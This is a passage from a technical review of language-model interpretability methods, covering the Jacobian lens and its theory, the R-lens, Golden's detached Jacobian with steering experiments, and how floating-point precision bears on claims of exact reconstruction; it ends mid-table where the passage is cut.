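The review fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B on 25 prompts and found four or five overlapping bands instead of three. It reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and misspelled words, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, and suggests experimenter error or a weaker model as possible reasons. Users of the lens often need only one layer. *U-Space* (2026) sets this layer in advance at two-thirds of the depth of every model, for example layer 42 of 64.

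### A poor predictor of the next word

On the six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered more of these concepts than either older lens. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and substantial for the other four. On the two-step questions, removing the J-lens directions changed Sonnet 4.5's output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' corresponding directions.

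The J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the model's next-token distribution, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since they did not design the lens to anticipate the output. That is reasonable, but it means the J-lens will score poorly on tests of next-token prediction even if it works as intended.

An independent replication on GPT-2 ran into this problem too. A bug in the derivatives is unlikely, because the tester's new implementation passed two checks. With J(l) set to the identity, it reproduced the logit lens to the last bit. Its derivatives also matched the changes produced by slightly perturbing the network itself, with a maximum relative error of 8.4 × 10^-7. The second check used 64-bit numbers (float64) because the late residual vectors in GPT-2 are so large that 32-bit rounding hides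 the effect of a small change.

The tester fitted the Jacobian lens (J-lens) on 30 sequences and checked how highly it ranked the model's own top next token on 60 other prompts. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and practically the same at the other. Fitting on 150 sequences changed little. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the J-lens's average early rank in GPT-2 small from 8,320 to 408, still far worse than the logit lens.

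These results agree with what Gurnee and colleagues found on the same kind of test. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens also gave the tokens one to five positions ahead a probability thousands of times lower than the logit lens did. This is harder to explain away, because the J-lens averages effects on later positions. But this test also scores words in the text, not the unspoken intermediate concepts on which the J-lens did well in Sonnet 4.5. It's fair to conclude that the J-lens is a bad early predictor of GPT-2's output, but whether it finds intermediate concepts in models that small is untested.

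The replication also shows that rank can mislead. Once the tester kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the J-lens did better by rank at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of the same nine tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces.

### Which directions survive the averaging

An average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions in the residual stream keep a large effect after averaging. Write K(c, τ) for the Jacobian from h(l) at one position to the final vector τ positions later, in context c. Let G(c) be its average over τ from 1 to some maximum H, and let J be the average of G(c) over contexts. For a direction v of length 1, with |x| meaning the length of x, they define three quantities:

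magnitude: a(v) = average over c and τ of |K(c, τ) v|

lag coherence: ρ_τ(v) = (average over c of |G(c) v|) / a(v)

context coherence: ρ_c(v) = |J v| / (average over c of |G(c) v|)

Magnitude measures how much a small push along v typically changes the final vectors. Lag coherence measures how steady the effect is across later positions, and context coherence measures how similar it is across texts. Both lie between 0 and 1, because the length of the average of several vectors is never greater than the average of their lengths.

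If we multiply the three, both denominators cancel:

ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v) = |J v|

The leading singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so

σ_1(J) = maximum over all v of length 1 of ρ_c(v) ρ_τ(v) a(v)

Each further singular value maximises the same product among directions perpendicular to those already found. In an imaginary example with two contexts and two later positions, let every effect be a single number:

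| Direction | Context A | Context B | a | ρ_τ | ρ_c | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternating | 3, −2 | 3, −2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The alternating direction has the largest typical effect, but J stretches it only half as much as the steady one.

The product formula is an identity that holds for any collection of matrices, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test which directions in real models score high on each factor. Ostrow and colleagues fitted the lens on Wikipedia articles at the middle layer of four open models, from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen3-14B. On news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes, all three factors fell steadily from the first J-lens direction to the fiftieth. The J-lens directions were also consistently more coherent than random ones. The directions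 along which the vectors vary most also had large effects, nearly matching the J-lens on magnitude in Qwen3-14B, but their factors didn't follow such a clear order.

A more controlled toy experiment used a two-layer transformer trained to predict symbols generated by three hidden variables, each with a position on a ring of eight states. One variable stayed still, and the other two moved around the ring at different speeds. The lens should rank the stationary variable first and the fastest last. It produced this order in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

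### Does the lens miss grammar?

Ostrow and colleagues give the topic of a document as an example of a coherent feature and word type as an example of an incoherent one. If they are right, a probe could easily read parts of speech from a vector whose J-lens readout shows no trace of them.

This can happen in two ways. A noun might raise the scores of verbs at the next position and lower them at the one after, which would reduce ρ_τ. Or its effect might be confined to the next position. With H = 128, the value used in the tests on the open models, averaging shrinks such an effect by a factor of 128, but ρ_τ is still 1 and the loss shows up in a(v).

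But "filtered out" is too strong. The score of a word w, before normalisation, is a sum over the singular directions:

score(w) = sum over i of σ_i (u_i · w) (v_i · h)

The i-th input direction is v_i, J sends it to the output direction u_i, and w is the word's row of the unembedding matrix. A small σ_i weakens a feature's contribution, but a vector with a large enough component along v_i can make up for it. The theory starts at τ = 1, whereas Gurnee and colleagues include the current position, where a word's grammar may well have its largest effect. Nobody in these studies measured the coherence of a part-of-speech direction in a language model, so the claim about word type is still a plausible prediction.

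The evidence from Sonnet 4.5 only partly fits the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's vectors into simpler components and found that few of them line up with the J-lens's word directions. Low-level syntactic features dominate the rest, as the theory would suggest. They also gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the task was to supply the next word, the model produced an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared near the top of the J-lens. The word did appear there, at three positions in the same passage, when a preceding question asked for the part of speech. Similarly, "past" appeared when the question asked when the events took place, but never when the task was to continue the text.

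Coherence doesn't explain the tense result very well, because a story in the past tense usually stays in the past tense, so tense should have a steady effect on later words. A simpler explanation is that, unless someone asks about tense, it shows up as a shift towards words like "walked" rather than as a label, as with the older lenses. Even a lens with perfect coherence for tense would then fail to output the name of the tense.

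In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) found the same split for a non-grammatical feature, the language of a passage. Qwen3.6-27B read passages in different languages, each followed by one of several instructions. A task that required looking up the passage's language in a table raised the language's name in the J-lens by an average of 8.9 percentiles, compared with a yes/no question that did not need the language. The model answered both correctly 94% of the time. Yet one linear probe, with the same weights for every instruction, decoded the language far above chance under all of them. It was correct 57.5% of the time for the yes/no question and 80.8% when the task was to name the language, compared with 9.0% for a probe with shuffled labels.

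Mazaheri's results also depend on the choice of score. The difference between the two tasks peaked at layer 26 of 64 when measured in percentiles, which barely distinguish rank 1 from rank 25, and at layer 41 when measured on a logarithmic scale. Any claim about the layer at which a concept "appears" therefore requires settling on a score first.

For fast features, Ostrow and colleagues suggest multiplying each K(c, τ) by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω sets a frequency across positions. Setting ω = 0 gives the ordinary lens. Setting ω = π flips the sign at every other position, so the alternating direction in the table above would get a strength of 2.5 and the steady one zero. In the toy transformer, changing ω picked out variables of different speeds. They reported this for a single training run and have not yet tried the method on grammar in a language model.

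### The lens as a least-squares fit

A more familiar way to approximate the later layers by a matrix is to fit one by least squares, as in a ridge probe with λ = 0. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, connect this to the J-lens through a result known as Stein's lemma. If the vectors h follow a Gaussian distribution and f is the function from h to the average of the current and later final vectors, then

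average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)^-1

The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares fit. For example, if f(h) = h³ in one dimension and h is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the derivative, 3h², averages 3. The least-squares slope is the average of h⁴, which is also 3. If h is always close to either 1 or −1, the average derivative is still about 3, but the least-squares slope is about 1 because the best line joins the two clusters.

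Ostrow and colleagues object that real residual vectors are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this creates a bias and give an exact formula for it. In Qwen3-8B, they find that this bias and the error from the curvature of f both shrink towards the output, which they use to explain why the J-lens fails in early layers. That trend is believable, but their total is less so, because it adds a squared error in vectors to a squared difference between matrices, which are different kinds of quantity.

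It may even be fortunate that the least-squares slope and the average Jacobian differ. The review of the original paper argues that a regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures only the effect of adding a tiny amount of the concept. If the two methods gave the same matrix, the J-lens would lose this advantage over a regression on the same target.

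Yan and colleagues also measured which pairs of positions contribute most to J(l), using the squared size of each Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour, while others involved a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Yan and colleagues also report that the total falls with depth, but Mazaheri's paper gives a reason to ignore this comparison between layers. Rescaling the residual stream at each layer and adjusting the weights to compensate changes the size of J(l) without changing the function the model computes. Comparisons within a layer do not have this problem.

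Across six tasks, an intermediate concept reached the lens's top ten in an average of 18.7 places. Keeping only the top 20% of pairs raised this average to 22.1, while keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. The gain from the 20% filter was uneven, and two-step questions did slightly worse.

### Clearer readouts in early layers

Blank and colleagues, in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026), blame the noisy first third on errors that build up as derivatives pass backwards through many layers. Their R-lens changes three rules in the backward pass and leaves the model's actual computation alone:

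- It treats the size by which each normalisation divides a vector as a constant.
- It treats the input-dependent factor in the MLP's activation function as a constant. (The detached Jacobian also uses frozen factors of this kind.)
- Where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it gives each branch half the credit.

The last rule prevents double counting. For f(h) = h · h, the derivative is 2h, and multiplying it by h gives 2h², twice the true output. Halving the product gives h². *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the R-lens uses the same residual space and unembedding as the J-lens, so it can only change which words stand out from the same vocabulary.

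The difference between the two lenses can be large. In "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" on the token "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" top at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed it at that position. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models that Blank and colleagues tested, but its advantage grew with model size and was greatest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

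Blank and colleagues tested whether the directions behind these earlier words affect the model by removing them. On 30 two-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction in nearly all models. The exceptions were two smaller models, when the removal covered only the first half of the layers. So at least in these open models, the early layers looked emptier through the J-lens than they were. Blank and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell ten related concepts apart, and noted the first layer where accuracy reached 99%. The R-lens generally showed the concepts closer to that layer than the J-lens did, and for landmarks it showed them before that layer.

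## The detached Jacobian

Each lens described so far uses one fixed map per layer for every text, so it can only approximate a nonlinear model. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) computes a separate matrix for each token of each input. Together, these matrices turn the token embeddings into the model's final vector exactly. The method needs no training, but the matrices are valid only for the input that produced them.

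### Freezing part of a function

Many operations in a language model have the form

f(x) = A(x) · x

where A(x) is a number or matrix that itself depends on x. If we compute A for one particular input x* and hold it constant, what remains is A(x*) · x. This is linear in x, and at x = x* it equals f(x).

Swish, an activation function that many current models use in their MLPs, is a simple example:

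Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.8808. Freezing it gives the map 0.8808x, and 0.8808 × 2 = 1.7616, the true value of Swish(2). The ordinary derivative has a second term, because the sigmoid also changes with x:

Swish′(x) = sigmoid(x) + x · sigmoid(x) · (1 − sigmoid(x))

At x = 2 the derivative is 0.8808 + 0.2100 = 1.0908, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.1816, which is far too large. Adding the right constant gives the tangent line, which passes through the true value.

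| Function | Value at x = 2 | Value at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swish(x) | 1.7616 | 1.8709 |
| Frozen map, 0.8808x | 1.7616 | 1.8497 |
| Derivative times x, 1.0908x | 2.1816 | 2.2906 |
| Tangent line, 1.0908x − 0.4200 | 1.7616 | 1.8707 |

The frozen map gives the exact output at the point where it was frozen but is poor nearby. When the input moves from 2 to 2.1, it understates the change in output by about a fifth. The ordinary derivative predicts small changes well, which is why the Jacobian lens uses it, but without a constant term it gives the wrong output at the point itself.

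### Normalisation, activations and attention

Most current models normalise with RMSNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, r(x), and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Golden freezes only the divisor:

frozen norm(x) = G x / r(x*)

Here G is a diagonal matrix that holds the learned weights. With the simpler normalisation to length one, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the map frozen at (3, 4) divides by 5. This frozen map sends (6, 8) to (1.2, 1.6), but the true output is (0.6, 0.8).

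The ordinary Jacobian does much worse here. Multiplied by (3, 4), it gives (0, 0), because making the vector longer does not change the output at all. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, had derived the same problem for LayerNorm, an older normalisation that also subtracts the average. They multiplied each input entry by its derivative and added up the products. The total after passing back through the layer is only a fraction of what it should be:

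fraction = 1 − variance / (variance + ε)

The constant ε prevents division by zero. If the variance is 1 and ε is 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. They addressed this by freezing the divisor three years before Golden did.

The gated activation in Llama 3, SwiGLU, multiplies two branches entry by entry:

SwiGLU(x) = Swish(Wx) ⊗ Zx

Golden freezes the whole first branch at Swish(Wx*), so each entry of Zx is multiplied by a fixed number. Gemma 3 uses GELU, which is x times a factor between 0 and 1, and that factor can be frozen just as it is for Swish. ReLU is x times either 0 or 1, and needs no special treatment because its ordinary derivative already holds that factor constant.

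In an attention block, the output at position t is a weighted sum over the tokens it can attend to:

attention output(t) = sum over i of a(t, i) V x_i

V is a fixed matrix, but the weights a(t, i) depend on the vectors through softmax. Golden freezes the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two tokens, the output is 0.7 V x_1 + 0.3 V x_2, which is linear in both vectors. However, the map no longer reflects how the model computed 0.7 and 0.3. Ali and colleagues froze the same weights, and they note that doing so assigns zero credit for the output to the vectors that direct the attention.

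### Putting the layers together

For an input of one token, a frozen layer is a product of two matrices:

h(l+1) = (I + M)(I + B) h(l)

B is the frozen attention block and M the frozen MLP, each including its normalisation, and the identity matrices come from the residual connections. Multiplying the layers together gives one matrix for the whole model. With several tokens, attention adds matrices that link positions, and the result is

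y = J_1 x_1 + J_2 x_2 + ... + J_k x_k

where y is the model's final vector at the last position. Each J_i depends on the entire text but multiplies only the embedding of token i.

Golden computes the matrices J_i with automatic differentiation software. A command called detach makes the software treat a quantity as constant when it takes derivatives. With A(x*) held constant, the derivative of A(x*) · x is A(x*), so the Jacobian of a network with these commands in the right places, called the detached Jacobian, is the set of matrices J_i. Detaching changes only the derivatives, so the model's predictions stay the same, as *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out for a related set of rules.

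The sum above has no constant term, which requires a model without additive biases. Suppose a network has two layers with biases b1 and b2, and R is the frozen activation between them. Then

W2 R (W1 x + b1) + b2 = W2 R W1 x + (W2 R b1 + b2)

The bracket is constant for this input, so the map is affine. Another input changes R, and therefore the constant. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, call it the net bias. In networks that remove noise from images, they found that the net bias stayed small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly beyond them, while performance collapsed. Removing every bias largely solved the problem. It also made each output exactly equal to the ordinary Jacobian times the input. Golden's method extends this idea to language models.

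Many open language models have no biases in their linear layers. In a model that has them, such as GPT-2, the sum needs an extra constant vector. Biases on the attention queries and keys don't contribute to this vector, because they only affect the attention weights a(t, i), which are frozen. *Beyond Components* (2025) folds biases into the matrix by appending a 1 to the input, but the constant still doesn't belong to any token.

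Normalisation stops the ordinary Jacobian from working in a transformer, even when the biases are removed. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(ax) = a f(x) for any positive number a. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) reports that adding a single LayerNorm increases the violation of this rule by four orders of magnitude, to about 0.9.

### Exactness is cheap

Golden's main example is the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". In Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the sum of detached products matches the model's final vector almost to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction is far from that vector. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden's earlier version (2025), covered models up to a compressed Llama with 70 billion parameters, at lower precision.

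This confirms that Golden froze the right quantities and that the code works. It can't confirm much more than that, because the algebra guarantees the match. An exact matrix is easy to find for any function at all. For any input x other than zero and any output y, the matrix

M = y x′ / |x|²

sends x exactly to y, since x′x = |x|². Someone could write it down after seeing one input and one output, without opening the model. Golden's matrices come from the model's weights, so they are not this trivial map, but exactness alone cannot tell the two apart. In Llama 3.2 3B, each vector has 3,072 entries. A prompt of eight tokens therefore has eight matrices with about 75 million entries between them, and an exact reconstruction puts only 3,072 conditions on those entries.

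Even with the model's weights fixed, the choice of what to freeze is partly arbitrary. For example, if f = x1 · x2, the output at (2, 3) is 6. Freezing x1 gives the row (0, 2), which attributes the whole output to x2, while freezing x2 gives (3, 0), which attributes it all to x1. Averaging the two rows gives (1.5, 1), which attributes half to each. All three rows give exactly 6 when multiplied by the input. The same choice arises in SwiGLU, where Golden freezes the Swish branch and the R-lens from the previous section splits the credit between the branches. Both are reasonable, but they attribute the output to the inputs differently, and perfect reconstruction is not a reason to prefer either one.

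So whatever evidence there is for the detached Jacobian as an explanation has to come from what the matrices contain.

### Few directions, readable words

Golden decomposes each J_i into singular directions, as Ostrow and colleagues did for the Jacobian lens. The input directions are called right singular vectors, and the output directions left singular vectors. To summarise how many directions matter, Golden uses the stable rank:

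stable rank = (sum of squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 102/100 = 1.02. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. The lowest possible value is 1, so a single direction dominates each of these matrices. This is weak evidence for Golden's conclusion that the models work in extremely low-dimensional subspaces, because the trivial map has a stable rank of exactly 1 for every function, however complicated.

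Golden also decodes the singular vectors into words, by comparing the right ones with the input embeddings and multiplying the left ones by the unembedding matrix. Llama 3.2 3B continued the Marin prompt with "most". Its left singular vectors gave candidates such as "most" and "first", and its right singular vectors gave "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that had no clear relation to the prompt. The largest rows and columns of the matrices gave similar words.

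The trivial map would pass this test too. Its right singular vector is the input token's embedding and its left singular vector is the final vector, so the decoded words would be the input token and the prediction. The singular vectors with smaller singular values are more informative, because the trivial map has rank one and lacks them. For the phrase "The broken", the second vector in Qwen 3 4B included Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. For "Will break", the second vector in Llama 3.2 3B included "promises" and "confidentiality". Golden counted 38 of the 100 phrases with related non-English words in Qwen's secondary vectors, and 14 with more abstract associations in Llama than in Qwen.

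These examples suggest that the matrices carry associations beyond the predicted word. People easily find connections in short lists, so a useful check would be to pair each phrase with vectors from a different phrase and count how often the words still look related. Golden also takes the words for "Will break" to indicate "a capacity to reason about abstract concepts", but a few nouns are weak evidence for that.

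### Layer by layer

The same procedure works for intermediate vectors. If the computation stops at layer l, the detached Jacobian gives the matrices that produce h(l) from the embeddings. Golden also computes separate matrices for what each attention block and MLP adds to the residual stream.

On the Marin prompt, the singular vectors of Qwen 3 14B gave unintelligible words in the early layers. By layer 25 of 40, they gave "largest", "bridge" and "exit". "Coast" and "route" had appeared by layer 28, and by layer 33 the top word for the first token was the model's prediction, "only". In the earlier version, Llama 3.1 8B moved from general bridge words to places around San Francisco and then to its prediction, "Golden".

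The step from vectors to words applies the final unembedding matrix to intermediate directions, so this apparent formation of a prediction is open to the same objection as the logit lens. The matrices that lead to layer 5 are as exact as those that lead to layer 33, so the gibberish at layer 5 may come only from the decoding. Golden also compared the singular vectors directly, without decoding them into words. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the top two singular vectors at each of the first 10 layers had little in common with those at the last layer. The similarity began to increase at layer 11, well before the top vector decoded to "only" at layer 19.

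The stable rank of the matrices fell steadily with depth. It also fell at the outputs of the attention blocks and MLPs, except for a slight rise at layer 3. When Golden considered each layer's transformation without the layers before it, the stable rank instead peaked sharply near the end of the model.

The steady fall in stable rank could partly be a by-product of multiplying matrices. Suppose every layer doubles one direction and leaves another unchanged. One layer has singular values of 2 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.25. The product of three layers has singular values of 8 and 1 and a stable rank of 1.016, even though the layers are identical. Measuring an untrained model would show how much of the fall is due to training.

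The residual stream can have many dimensions even if each detached Jacobian has a low stable rank, because each matrix is computed for a single text. If a thousand texts each have a rank-one matrix that points in a different direction, their residual vectors can spread over a thousand dimensions. A linear probe uses the vectors from all the texts, so we can infer little about what it could find from the stable rank of any one matrix.

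### Steering with a matrix

Golden also uses the matrices to change what a model writes. The first step is to compute the detached Jacobian up to some layer L for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", which the model continues with "Bridge". Golden then multiplies those matrices by the embeddings of a new prompt and mixes the result into the new prompt's own vectors:

steered h(L) = λ h(L, new) + (1 − λ) J(L, steering phrase) x(new)

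The remaining layers run as usual. At layer 24 of 36, this changed Qwen 3 8B's continuation of "Here is a painting of the" to "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Gemma 3 12B, given a prompt about going to New York, wrote about a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge". Golden gives three examples, calls them pilot results, and argues that they show that the matrices record real semantic content.

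In a 2026 comment on the Jacobian lens, Golden attributes the success of steering to the matrices being exact rather than approximate. This is hard to accept because the matrices are exact only for "The Golden Gate", and steering applies them to the embeddings of a different prompt. Golden's paper states that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance from the original input.

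The low stable rank is a better explanation. A matrix dominated by one direction sends nearly every input along that direction, so the multiplication mostly adds a bridge-related vector of some size and sign. This is close to ordinary steering with a fixed vector, and the trivial map for "The Golden Gate" would do it too. Comparing the trivial map with the detached Jacobian on the same prompts would easily show whether Golden's matrices add anything.

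### Cost

Computing the full detached Jacobian for eight tokens took about 10 seconds in Llama 3.2 3B with 32-bit numbers, and about 20 seconds in Qwen 3 14B with 64-bit numbers. The demonstration notebooks for *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* run on a free cloud GPU. The method needs little computation compared with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split a model's vectors into simpler components. Training them takes substantial computation for every new model and layer, but a trained autoencoder works on any text, while the detached Jacobian must be recomputed for each text.

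For longer texts, Golden uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the largest singular vectors without building the matrix. Golden computed the top 16 for inputs of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. An 80-gigabyte GPU could handle inputs of more than 400 tokens when Golden computed only one singular vector per token. Keeping only the largest singular vectors gives up the exact reconstruction, but that matters little if the singular vectors are the main interest.

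### Golden's case for the method

The review of the Jacobian lens paper distinguishes methods that find which variables a model represents from methods that show how the model computes them, and places the Jacobian lens in the first group. Golden replies in the 2026 comment that a Jacobian can also belong to the second group, because the detached Jacobian captures exactly how a model computes its output for one particular input.

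The image networks are the best argument for this view, because researchers learned how these networks work from the Jacobian. Each row is an image showing how much each noisy pixel contributes to one cleaned pixel. From these images, Mohan and colleagues could see that the networks averaged over uniform areas without crossing edges, and over wider areas when there was more noise. Most singular values were close to zero. A patch of 40 by 40 pixels has 1,600 dimensions, and the number of effective ones fell roughly in inverse proportion to the noise level.

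Language models lack two things that helped there. Each row of the detached Jacobian is a list of weights on the entries of an embedding, and the individual entries have no obvious meaning. Also, in a ReLU network without biases, the same Jacobian stays valid for all inputs in a small region, whereas Golden's matrices hold only at a single point. Golden considers this second difference less important for language, because the inputs are always embeddings of real tokens and the points between them never occur. That's true, but it also means that the smallest possible change to an input is replacing one token with another. The matrices for "The bridge out of Marin is the" can't be used to predict what the model would do with "The tunnel out of Marin is the", and an account of how a model computes its answer should help with such predictions.

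Ali and colleagues offer some evidence that freezing is useful for explanation. They scored each input token by multiplying its embedding by the derivatives, with only the attention weights and normalisation divisors frozen. Then they added or removed tokens according to their scores and tracked how the model's output changed. On most of the tasks, their scores beat existing methods, including the same calculation with ordinary derivatives. Algebra alone does not guarantee that result. They tested text and image classifiers rather than current language models, and they did not freeze the activations. The same test could still be used on Golden's matrices.

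### A linear map for every word, and no linear probe

A linear probe has to use the same weights for every example, while the detached Jacobian gets new ones each time. The four-word model from the first section shows how much difference this makes. One of its labelings put "walk" and "jumped" in one class and "walked" and "jump" in the other, and no straight line could separate them. The function (x2² − x1²)/4 computes that label, and it has the form A(x) · x with A(x) = (−x1/4, x2/4). Freezing A at each word gives:

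| Word | Vector | Frozen row | Row times vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk | (0, 2) | (0, ½) | +1 |
| walked | (2, 0) | (−½, 0) | −1 |
| jump | (−2, 0) | (½, 0) | −1 |
| jumped | (0, −2) | (0, −½) | +1 |

Every word has an exact linear map to its label, but the label is not linearly decodable because the map differs from word to word. Choosing the right map is a nonlinear step that requires already knowing which word it is.

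## How much numerical precision an exactness claim needs

Mathematically, the detached Jacobian reproduces a model's final vector exactly. But a computer rounds nearly every result it calculates, so two algebraically equal formulas usually give slightly different numbers. To judge an exactness claim, we need to know how large a difference rounding can cause.

### Floating-point numbers

In the notation of the textbook chapter *Floating Point Arithmetic* (2002), a binary floating-point number has the form

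y = ±m × 2^(e − t)

where m is a whole number with t binary digits and e sets the scale. Since t is the same for every number in a format, large numbers are farther apart than small ones. In float16, t is 11. Numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/1024 apart, and numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so 2,049 doesn't exist in this format.

Machine epsilon is the gap between 1 and the next larger number a format can represent. Rounding to the nearest representable number changes a value by at most half of machine epsilon, relative to the value's size. This half is called the unit roundoff. *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018) lists it for the three shorter formats below, and doubling those figures gives machine epsilon.

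| Format | Binary digits (t) | Machine epsilon | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7.8 × 10^-3 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float16 | 11 | 9.8 × 10^-4 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float64 | 53 | 2.2 × 10^-16 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

Many developers release their language models in bfloat16, which has the range of float32 but only about three significant decimal digits.

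### How rounding errors grow

A program that adds up ones in float16 never gets past 2,048. The next total, 2,049, lies halfway between the nearest float16 values, 2,048 and 2,050, and the usual rule for ties picks 2,048. The order of additions also matters, since (2,048 + 1) + 1 gives 2,048 but 2,048 + (1 + 1) gives 2,050. For this reason, mathematically identical computations may give different bits, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for PyTorch, the software library that Golden uses. Results can also change between releases, or between a CPU and a GPU.

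Each entry of a matrix-vector product is a sum. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sum over the entries of a residual vector has 3,072 terms. In the worst case, the rounding error grows in proportion to the number of terms. If the individual errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of terms, which is about 55 here. In float64, the estimated error is 3 × 10^-13 in the worst case and 6 × 10^-15 with random signs, relative to the sum of the terms' absolute values.

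Cancellation makes the relative error worse. In float32, the number 1000.0001 is stored as about 1000.00012, which is a close approximation. Subtracting 1000 adds no error, but it removes the correct leading digits and leaves 0.00012 instead of 0.0001, which is 22% too large.

Very large activations cause the same kind of problem, so the GPT-2 test of the Jacobian lens needed float64 for its derivative check. In bfloat16, the next number after 2,048 is 2,064, so if a block adds 7 to a residual stream entry of 2,048, the entry doesn't change. Large values can also overflow in an intermediate step even when the final answer would fit. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, the length of the vector (10^20, 10^20) comes out as infinity in float32 because the squares are too large. Normalisation also squares its inputs, and in float16 the square of 256 is already above the limit.

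A program's arithmetic can be more or less precise than the number format it names. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a fast mode for float32 multiplication, TF32, that uses only the first 10 bits after the leading digit, about the same precision as float16. PyTorch turns it off by default for matrix products but on for convolutions. GPUs also typically add up float16 products in float32, which is more accurate than adding them in float16. The survey *Floating-point arithmetic* notes that manufacturers often document the arithmetic of machine-learning hardware so poorly that it is very difficult to prove anything about how an algorithm behaves on it.

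### Three measures of reconstruction error

The earlier version of Golden's paper reports the standard deviation of the errors divided by the standard deviation of the output's entries, which was about 10^-3 in float16 and 10^-6 in float32. The later version reports the usual relative error, the length of the error vector divided by the length of the output vector, which was about 10^-14 in float64.

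The two ratios are close when the errors and the outputs both average about zero. Otherwise the first can be low even when the errors are large. If every entry of a reconstruction were too large by exactly 5, the errors would have a standard deviation of zero, so the reconstruction would get a perfect score. The ratio of lengths would reflect this error, but it can be tiny even when a small entry is badly wrong. Reconstructing (100, 0.001) as (100, 0.002) doubles the second entry, yet the relative error is only 0.00001.

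The later version also checks the entries one at a time. The test in PyTorch's *torch.allclose* requires, for every entry i,

|a_i − b_i| ≤ atol + rtol × |b_i|

where a and b are the two vectors, atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. A single entry outside its limit fails the whole test. Golden's reconstructions passed with both tolerances at 10^-13. An entry of 1 could then be off by 2 × 10^-13. An entry of 0.001 could be off by about 10^-13, which is 10^-10 of its own size, so the test is less strict for small entries. PyTorch's default tolerances, 10^-8 and 10^-5, are much too loose for an exactness claim. One of the examples in its documentation passes although one entry is 10^-8 in the first vector and 10^-9 in the second.

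Golden describes the tolerance of 10^-13 as about 50 times machine epsilon, but it is about 450 times. The relative error of 10^-14 is about 45 times machine epsilon, so Golden may have mixed up the two figures. The mistake remains in the journal version and also appears in Golden's workshop paper. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion, because 450 epsilons is still only a tenth of a trillionth.

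### Rounding errors shrink with epsilon, missing terms do not

A small error at one precision could come from rounding or from a small term that the reconstruction leaves out. Repeating the calculation at another precision can separate the two, because roughly

measured error = c × machine epsilon + size of the missing term

where c depends on the length of the sums and the amount of cancellation. If nothing is missing, the error falls in step with machine epsilon. If something is missing, the error stops falling when it reaches the size of that term.

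Suppose someone reconstructs a model but forgets the small constant in its final RMSNorm. The correct divisor is the square root of v + 0.00001, where v is the average squared entry. If v is 500, leaving out the constant changes the output by a factor of 1 + 10^-8. In float32, numbers near 500 are about 0.00003 apart, so 500 + 0.00001 rounds back to 500, and the faulty reconstruction gives exactly the same divisor as the model. In float64 the difference is plain, at 45 million times machine epsilon. If rounding elsewhere contributes ten epsilons, the measured errors would be:

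| Format | Nothing missing | Constant missing |
|---|---|---|
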